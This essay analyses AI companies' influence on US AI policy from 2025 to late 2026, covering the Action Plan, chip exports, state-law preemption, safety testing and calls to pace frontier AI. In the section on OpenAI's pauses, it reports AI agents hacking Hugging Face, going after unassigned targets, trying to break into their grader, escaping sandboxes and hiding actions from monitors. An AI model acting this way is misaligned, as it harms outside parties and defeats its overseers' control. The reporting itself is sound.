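The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the space race. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. The rest is recommendations to federal agencies, and Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 of them.

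Several of the plan's recommendations closely match Anthropic's requests. Officials wanted the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks, recruit leading AI researchers, and help companies protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. They also wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from an advanced language model to have access to one. Anthropic had asked for new census questions about AI, but officials recommended only a study of AI's effects on jobs using data that agencies already collected. Anthropic wrote on the day the plan was published that many of the recommendations reflected its filing.

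The plan also included several of OpenAI's ideas, among them exemptions from environmental review for data centers and a program to sell American AI abroad. OpenAI had proposed one burden for AI companies, a duty to supply computing power to public universities, but the plan made it a voluntary partnership. Meta wanted support for open models, and the plan included a section on them. Officials wrote there that such models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value," which was nearly the same argument Meta had used.

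These matches don't prove that officials copied anyone, because many respondents had asked for the same things. Reactions to the plan don't show whose requests shaped it either. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said it read like a "wish list" for Silicon Valley's biggest AI firms. OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the plan, but so did business groups and software companies such as the Business Roundtable and Box, whose statements The American Presidency Project collected. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, found that groups worried about AI safety were pleasantly surprised as well.

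Officials left out requests for a national target for new power capacity, a transmission act and a duty for developers to publish their safety tests. Anthropic said it would have liked more on publishing safety tests. Officials also added a condition that the leading companies had not requested, under which agencies could buy language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias." In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Sorelle Friedler called this condition interference in private companies' decisions about speech.

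Copyright was the most obvious omission. Georgetown Law called the silence on fair use a "surprising snub to the AI industry." Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee, also writing for Brookings, thought the industry had won anyway, because Trump said in his speech that day that paying for every piece of training data was "not doable" and that China was not doing it. His remark indicated that the administration was unlikely to act against the companies, but it did not give them the legal protection they wanted, since judges decide what counts as fair use.

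### No AGI and no date

The plan's main text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. Officials gave no year by which AI would reach any level of ability. Transformer wrote that the plan "conspicuously avoids" AGI, and quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, who called it a missed opportunity to discuss people losing control of AI systems. An opinion piece in Insurance Journal, *Viewpoint* (2025), made a similar complaint.

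Officials came closest to a forecast when they warned that the most powerful models could soon create "novel national security risks," for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Officials also wrote that AI models showed promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. They proposed automated laboratories for materials science, chemistry, biology, neuroscience and other fields, but did not mention AI research. Google's filing had also discussed using AI for science without mentioning its use in AI research.

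Officials also had a different reason from Anthropic's for wanting to win the race. They wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This is an argument about market share, close to OpenAI's plan to sell to every country outside China's orbit, and it holds even if the technology improves slowly and a lead doesn't compound. Officials assumed that the American lead was short. They wanted to study the risks of American models partly because those risks were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have.

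Officials also thought companies were adopting AI too slowly. They blamed distrust, complicated rules and a lack of standards, particularly in large organizations such as hospitals, and wrote that a shortage of good models or tools was not necessarily the obstacle. Someone who expected Nobel-level systems by 2027 could share this concern, but would probably also have discussed what those systems would do. The plan's proposals on jobs show how undecided officials were about AI's effects. They promised that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it, but also proposed money to retrain people who lost their jobs to AI and a research office to plan for a range of possible effects.

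Officials adopted OpenAI's and Anthropic's language about competition and some of their requests, but not their predictions. Most of the plan's recommendations are consistent with officials believing the forecasts and leaving them out to avoid alarming the public, but the plan gives no direct evidence that they did.

### Permits, power and guarantees

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and one of them sped up permits for data centers. The IAPP pointed out that the orders bind federal agencies, while the plan does not. The data center order applies to projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, a large amount for a factory but a small one for an AI company. In the plan, officials also proposed letting data centers use a coordinated federal review process for major projects, opening federal land to them and their power plants, and looking into a nationwide permit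 under the Clean Water Act.

These measures benefit everyone who builds large data centers, whatever they predict about AI. Electric utilities had forecast only demand for electricity, and the plan also endorsed their requests for faster connection of reliable power plants and new nuclear generation. Officials agreed that the country needed more power quickly but did not adopt Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027.

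The administration was already moving in this direction before the companies wrote to it. Trump created a National Energy Dominance Council in February 2025, a month before the filings were due, and the plan lists it among the steps he had already taken. The filings may have helped bring data centers into a policy Trump would have followed anyway for oil, gas and factories.

The public was less enthusiastic. In early 2026 several of the largest AI companies pledged to pay for the power their data centers needed, so that households would not. The pledges reversed part of what the companies had wanted, since OpenAI had asked the government to help finance power and transmission. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters in that month's elections said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of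 candidate.

Government guarantees caused a public argument in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance the company's chips. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers pay the lenders if the borrower can't, so the lenders charge less interest. Friar soon said she had not meant to ask for one. Sacks wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman then said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, though he supported them for American chip factories.

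But in March OpenAI had listed government guarantees among its suggestions for financing infrastructure, and the data center order had told the Commerce Department to offer large projects financial support, which could include loans and loan guarantees. The administration was therefore willing to consider this kind of help in general, and objected when it appeared to be for one company. Sacks's reason also limits how far a company can use the race with China to justify help for itself, because the country doesn't need any particular company to survive if several American companies can win the race.

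### Anthropic's record on chips

Anthropic made the clearest forecast, and of its requests, the one for chip controls depended most on that forecast. That request had poor results for most of the next two years.

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic filed, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China. For about three months Anthropic had what it wanted, although members of Congress and former officials had also been pressing for this. In May, Commerce withdrew the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had asked for a looser rule, while Anthropic had asked officials to keep the rule and tighten it.

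The administration reversed its position on the H20 in July, about a week before it published a plan calling for "creative approaches" to enforcing chip controls. Anthropic quoted the plan in arguing against the decision. It conceded that Huawei's chips had more raw computing power than the H20, but wrote that Huawei struggled to make enough of them. It also argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, which limits how fast it can run a reasoning model. Officials had just rejected Anthropic's main request, but its response did not repeat its 2027 date for powerful AI or explain why that date mattered. It wrote only that such systems would come "in the coming years."

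In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues attribute this to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had built a close relationship with Trump. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. A US official called the exports "minimal" in testimony that July, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

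US officials approved the sales, so these small numbers don't mean that they had come to agree with Anthropic. Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 the year before, which may help explain the low numbers. But if China did get few chips, Anthropic's policy goal was partly met even though the company failed to persuade officials.

Anthropic's position improved in late 2026. On November 16, Commerce issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. In May, Anthropic had asked the government to close that loophole. A week after the rule, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to a list of those that need special permission to buy American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Congress was considering going further in the annual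 defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some kind of chip restriction.

Anthropic's forecast probably did not cause this change. The new rule came during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, just after newspapers reported that Commerce had approved buyers with ties to blacklisted companies. An official could enforce the law against smuggling and corporate misconduct without any view about AI in 2027. Anthropic's earlier warnings about smuggling, which Nvidia had dismissed, probably mattered more than its predictions.

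### Testing and the renamed safety institute

Anthropic did better on testing. Officials kept the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though they could have closed it. The plan gave it a long list of jobs, such as testing whether American models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and checking Chinese models for hidden flaws and Communist Party talking points.

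The plan also recommended research into AI interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and control (keeping it within limits set by people). This was a surprise, because the administration had been impatient with talk of safety. It is the best evidence that someone's warnings about powerful AI had reached the people writing the plan.

Anthropic may have been one source. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to sort the full set. They found that companies rarely argued for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. But universities and advocacy groups argued for it too. OpenAI and Google also wanted the government to test models, but as part of a federal system that would replace state rules.

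If Anthropic did persuade officials, its test results may have been more useful than its forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. It had reported that its newest model was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons, and the government could check that finding itself. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Environmental rules differ greatly from AI policy, but a White House official would also find it hard to use a prediction backed by few reasons.

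The testing is also weaker than Anthropic wanted. Transformer noted that companies did not have to evaluate their models. In the Brookings collection, Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could recruit the experts they needed after the administration had dismissed so many federal workers. Raj Korpan wrote in the same collection that the National Science Foundation, which was given much of the research under the plan, had lost more than 1,600 grants.

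### The long attempt to override state law

More companies asked for preemption than for anything else, and it was the request the government tried hardest to grant, but it had not succeeded by December 2026. After the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium, officials used the plan to propose the weaker step of having agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, though agencies were not to interfere with "prudent" laws. The White House also asked the public which federal regulations held AI back, and had received hundreds of comments by October 2025, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025).

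Trump's order of December 11, 2025, went further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president can't cancel state laws on his own. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission also lacked that power.

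This pressure had some effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to consumers, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued. In Utah, the White House told the Senate's Republican leader that a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable." Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without opposition and then died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

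Other states passed AI laws despite the pressure. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House about 781 state AI bills. CCIA counted 1,134 in all of 2025, of which 131 passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

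Congress came closest to a deal in the summer of 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would also place legal obligations on companies, whereas OpenAI's 2025 proposal paired preemption with a voluntary partnership.

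The bill then moved away from what the companies wanted. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that her new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, a subject OpenAI and Anthropic had left out of their March 2025 filings. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes.

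Predictions of fast progress helped opponents of preemption. At a debate described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia objected to blocking state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Dario Amodei had made the same point about blocking them for ten years. Companies that wanted preemption had to convince lawmakers that AI was moving too fast for fifty sets of rules, but not so fast that suspending those rules would be dangerous.

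### Did the companies that forecast powerful AI do better?

Companies that made forecasts do not seem to have received special treatment. On requests that many organizations shared, they got the same result as companies that made none. OpenAI, Microsoft and the utilities all benefited from faster permits, and OpenAI, Google, Uber and JPMorgan Chase all failed to get preemption. These results can't show whether OpenAI's remarks about AGI helped, because a permit rule or a federal statute applies to everyone.

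The dispute over chips is a better test of whether forecasts helped, because Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite things. Anthropic argued from a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Nvidia argued that American companies should not give up the Chinese market and that Huawei would take their place. Nvidia won on the diffusion rule in May 2025, on the H20 in July and on the H200 in December. Its argument did not require officials to believe forecasts of AGI, and would have been weaker if they had.

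Requests made only by companies that had forecast powerful AI mostly failed too. Officials set no 50-gigawatt target and did not require developers to publish their safety tests. Anthropic's successes were on subjects where the government already had an office or a policy, such as CAISI and federal purchasing of AI, and where granting the request upset nobody powerful. OpenAI did best with requests, such as faster permits, that would have made sense even if it had never mentioned AGI.

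The forecasts may have helped all the companies equally by creating the sense of urgency behind the whole plan, and a comparison between companies would miss that. Officials who thought AI was just another kind of software might not have issued three executive orders on it in a day. But the administration had called for "global AI dominance" in January 2025, before it received any filings, so the companies would have had to influence it earlier, through other channels.

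There are also only about eight requests, most of them decided by the same few people, and the companies differ in many ways besides their forecasts. Anthropic may have lost on chips because its opponent was one of the most valuable companies in the world, and a forecast from OpenAI or Google on the same subject might have fared better. The results also depend on the administration, since one that was worried about AI might have given more weight to a forecast with a date.

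Research on public comments gives little reason to expect a clear answer about whether the forecasts helped. Tran and colleagues describe computational studies that compared large numbers of comments with the final rules and found, at best, weak links between what people asked for and what they got. In one study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other researchers have found that businesses have more influence than other commenters. These findings concern binding rules, and officials had even less obligation to respond to comments on the Action Plan. Tran and colleagues also warn that a policy matching an industry's wishes does not by itself prove that the industry captured its regulator.

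Most of the persuading probably happened outside the written filings. Altman stood next to Trump at the White House to announce Stargate seven weeks before OpenAI sent its comment. Transformer reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and OpenAI spent $620,000. About two weeks after that quarter ended, the administration reversed itself on the H20. Lobbying disclosures give total spending and broad topics, but not what anyone said about AGI in a meeting, and there is no public transcript of Huang's conversations with Trump.

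Some of this evidence could come out in 2027. The Democrats who will run congressional committees from January have promised to investigate chip exports and the White House's ties to the industry, and Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey joking about how many subpoenas there will be. Emails and drafts of the plan could show whether anyone in the White House discussed AGI while writing it, and whether officials removed mentions of AGI or never included any.

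## What the companies said and did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention AI that speeds up AI research in their March 2025 filings. In 2026 they made it a main reason for slowing down, and they argued this to an administration that wanted to go faster. A company looking only for favors would have had little reason to do that, so their 2026 statements are better evidence of their motives than the filings are. The evidence is still imperfect, because other events gave the companies reasons to sound cautious, whatever they expected from AI. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July, and in November Anthropic sold shares to the public and Democrats won both houses of Congress.

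### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's most damaging dispute with the government was over how the military could use Claude, and it did not depend on any forecast of powerful AI. The Defense Department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department, which had a $200 million agreement with Anthropic at the time, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work.

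The company could hope for some benefit, since some researchers and customers prefer a developer that sets such limits, but that was uncertain and the harm was immediate. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic would accept official anger to keep a policy, but it is no evidence that Anthropic expected powerful AI by 2027, because a company could object to autonomous weapons while thinking AI would remain an ordinary technology.

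Anthropic also kept its ties to the security agencies. In June the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The order suggests that officials did not think Anthropic was exaggerating its models' abilities, though they could have judged this from existing models without accepting any predictions about future ones.

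### A request for the option to slow down

On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's account of how much of its development work the company now gives to Claude. They wrote that AI able to design its successor without human help was not inevitable but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Favaro and Clark had argued only that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause," and they expected Anthropic to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They thought this would be harder to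 verify than an arms treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They wrote that if one laboratory stopped alone, the main effect would be that another took the lead.

Nobody had met those conditions, so the promise did not yet bind Anthropic. The following week, Amodei asked for rules that would have bound the company sooner. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for several dangers, including automated AI research. Anthropic had not mentioned that subject to the White House in March 2025.

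In a December 2025 post described in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, and signing did not oblige either company to do so, so a developer that feared losing a race could sign without much sacrifice.

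### OpenAI's pauses

In July, while OpenAI was testing a large group of its agents on hacking tasks, they attacked Hugging Face's computers. The agents went after targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the system grading their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety a month later, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment in which a developer runs risky software).

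In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late in September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits during internal tests.

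Damage control explains most of the pauses. Each one followed an incident, and the September pause ended once OpenAI had made repairs. Even a developer that thought AI was ordinary software would stop a program that kept breaking into other people's systems. But OpenAI also used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own defenses, and they found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Outside reviewers at METR and Redwood Research found another flaw, which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

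Losing eleven days matters little to a company that trains models all year. Holding back a flagship model costs more, because the company loses sales and a competitor can sell to its customers in the meantime. OpenAI held its model back only after its own tests went badly, so the decision is evidence that the company takes present dangers seriously, but little evidence of what it expects in 2028.

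The more surprising change was OpenAI's call on September 9 for mandatory national safety rules, after it had proposed a voluntary partnership in its 2025 filing. The company may have come to want regulation because its own agents had frightened it. National rules would also spread the cost of safety to competitors that had not just had a security scandal, and might displace the state laws OpenAI had been trying to escape since January 2025.

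### Amodei's call to slow down, and the president's refusal

Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

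Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he expected researchers to learn a lot from an extra "year or two."

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then try to include authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains leading models, wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI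 Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's alternative would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use a model to build the next one without selling it.

Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins," which is close to the language the companies had used when they asked for his help 18 months earlier. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. On September 29 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies could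 sign it without giving up anything, and the president could say the industry was policing itself, so the accord is weak evidence of what any of the signatories believed.

Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public) among the common readings of Amodei's essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus. Warning that AI is dangerously powerful does advertise the product, but promising to improve it more slowly is an odd way to raise the share price, unless investors were more worried about lawsuits and hostile regulators than about competitors. If the share sale were the motive, Anthropic's interest in slowing down should also have faded once it had the money.

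### The delayed model

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law on the most advanced models. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei said Anthropic had postponed by at least six weeks the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

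Anthropic's CEO wrote that a six-week delay was "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The stated purpose was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Security incidents did prompt OpenAI's pauses, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company believes what it says.

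Skeptics said Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a matter of principle. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reprinted that charge. A company with a late project would give the same explanation, and outsiders cannot inspect the schedule. Embedded evaluators might be able to, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given its evaluators the full access it promised, because both were protecting trade secrets.

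Freedom Bunker also noted that Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed the delay in late October. That helps Anthropic more than it hurts, because investors learned of the delay before they bought shares. The prospectus described a postponement of more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, while the November essay, written for the public and lawmakers, presented the delay as an example of slowing the frontier. Both descriptions could be true, but Anthropic gave each audience the reason most likely to please it.

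Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below the offering price the week before. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that Anthropic was defying its shareholders. The company also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

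Anthropic's smallest commitment, which attracted the most criticism, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he concluded that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

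His complaint is fair, judging by Anthropic's training schedule. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. If models keep arriving at that rate, a two-week wait would leave researchers using the previous model for two more weeks, missing only the new one's improvements over it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the gap between some of these models, so researchers would often be at least one model behind.

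Some critics saw a trick to make competitors wait while Anthropic caught up. The effect would depend on how Congress wrote the law. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same scope would delay whichever company was ahead, including Anthropic when it led, while those behind could continue. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, made the more familiar complaint that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Amodei's wish for the government to license testers with the power to block releases makes that a real risk, and it goes much further than the disclosure rules Anthropic supported in 2025.

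Amodei also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. Many Democrats, who were about to take over Congress, wanted the same. His position was not a response to their win, since he had opposed a ban on state rules in June 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress.

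Other critics thought the plan far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, said "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### A longer lead and a slower pace

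In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that AI that helps build its successors would widen it. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted American companies to slow down. The two positions are consistent if the purpose of a lead is to use it for safety, as Amodei had argued in his ChinaTalk interview in early February 2025. Anthropic had also written in May that a clear lead would leave time for caution.

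But the United States had not built the lead. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American laboratories were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The slowdown of a "year or two" he hoped for in September would use all of that, unless China slowed too. Even a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up to half of a six-month lead, but at most about an eighth of a 24-month one.

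Amodei's answer was to slow China as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists chip controls and measures against theft and copying, which are largely what Anthropic requested in May. In November he supported three export-control bills that members of Congress hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. Anthropic wanted restrictions on its Chinese competitors both when it argued for speed and when it argued for caution. A skeptic could suspect its motives, but Amodei gave both reasons in the ChinaTalk interview before he needed the second, which weakens that suspicion.

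The argument that a lead compounds is harder to reconcile with slowing down. If AI multiplies the speed of research, a leader loses more progress with each month of waiting than it would have a year before, and loses the most from the earliest months because everything later builds on them. Someone who cared only about making the lead permanent would refuse to wait. Amodei was proposing to give up some of the lead because he thought the process that would widen it could also escape human control. An official could accept either part of this reasoning, but the 2025 filings mentioned neither.

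### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's case for slowing down depends on whether AI is speeding up its research. The company published much more about this in 2026 than in 2025, and the results differ widely depending on the measure used.

| Measure | Date | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
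| Speed-up on a small training program | April 2026 | About 52 times, against 4 times for a skilled person | Anthropic, by timing the program |
| How much more researchers thought they produced with AI | March 2026 | About 4 times | A poll of 130 staff |
| The same question about a newer internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls on Slack |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
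| How fast Anthropic's models improve, against the earlier trend | October 2026 | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Clark described the same training-program test to Congress in 2025, when he credited Claude Opus 4 with a 200 percent speed-up. Anthropic now puts that model at about three times the starting speed, so the 200 percent was a gain on top of the original speed. By the same conversion, the engineer's 400 percent would be five times, but Anthropic now gives it as four times and says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach it. Anthropic also warned that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-times figure doesn't measure how much a real training run would speed up.

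The results shrink as the measure gets closer to overall progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic explained this with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for experiments, making the programming ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

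Anthropic announced in September that the share of its AI research led by Claude had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. OpenAI said the same month that it had built its promised automated research intern, which it defined as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, so the system fits that definition only loosely.

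The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

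The finding is far from certain. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so a model may improve faster on them than at real work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The researchers gave little weight to the Slack polls because employees answered them quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

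Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, and wrote that the redactions kept METR from "handing out a roadmap." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. That reason is equally plausible for a company worried about a race and for one protecting its business.

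METR's result still supports Amodei's September claim that AI had become the main reason for faster progress, though the low end of METR's range would not justify his phrase "drastically faster". The result also surprised skeptics such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. If Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, it would be admitting that its own rules now applied to its research.

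OpenAI has had no comparable outside assessment of its research. OpenAI claims "strong progress" toward the automated researcher it wants by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

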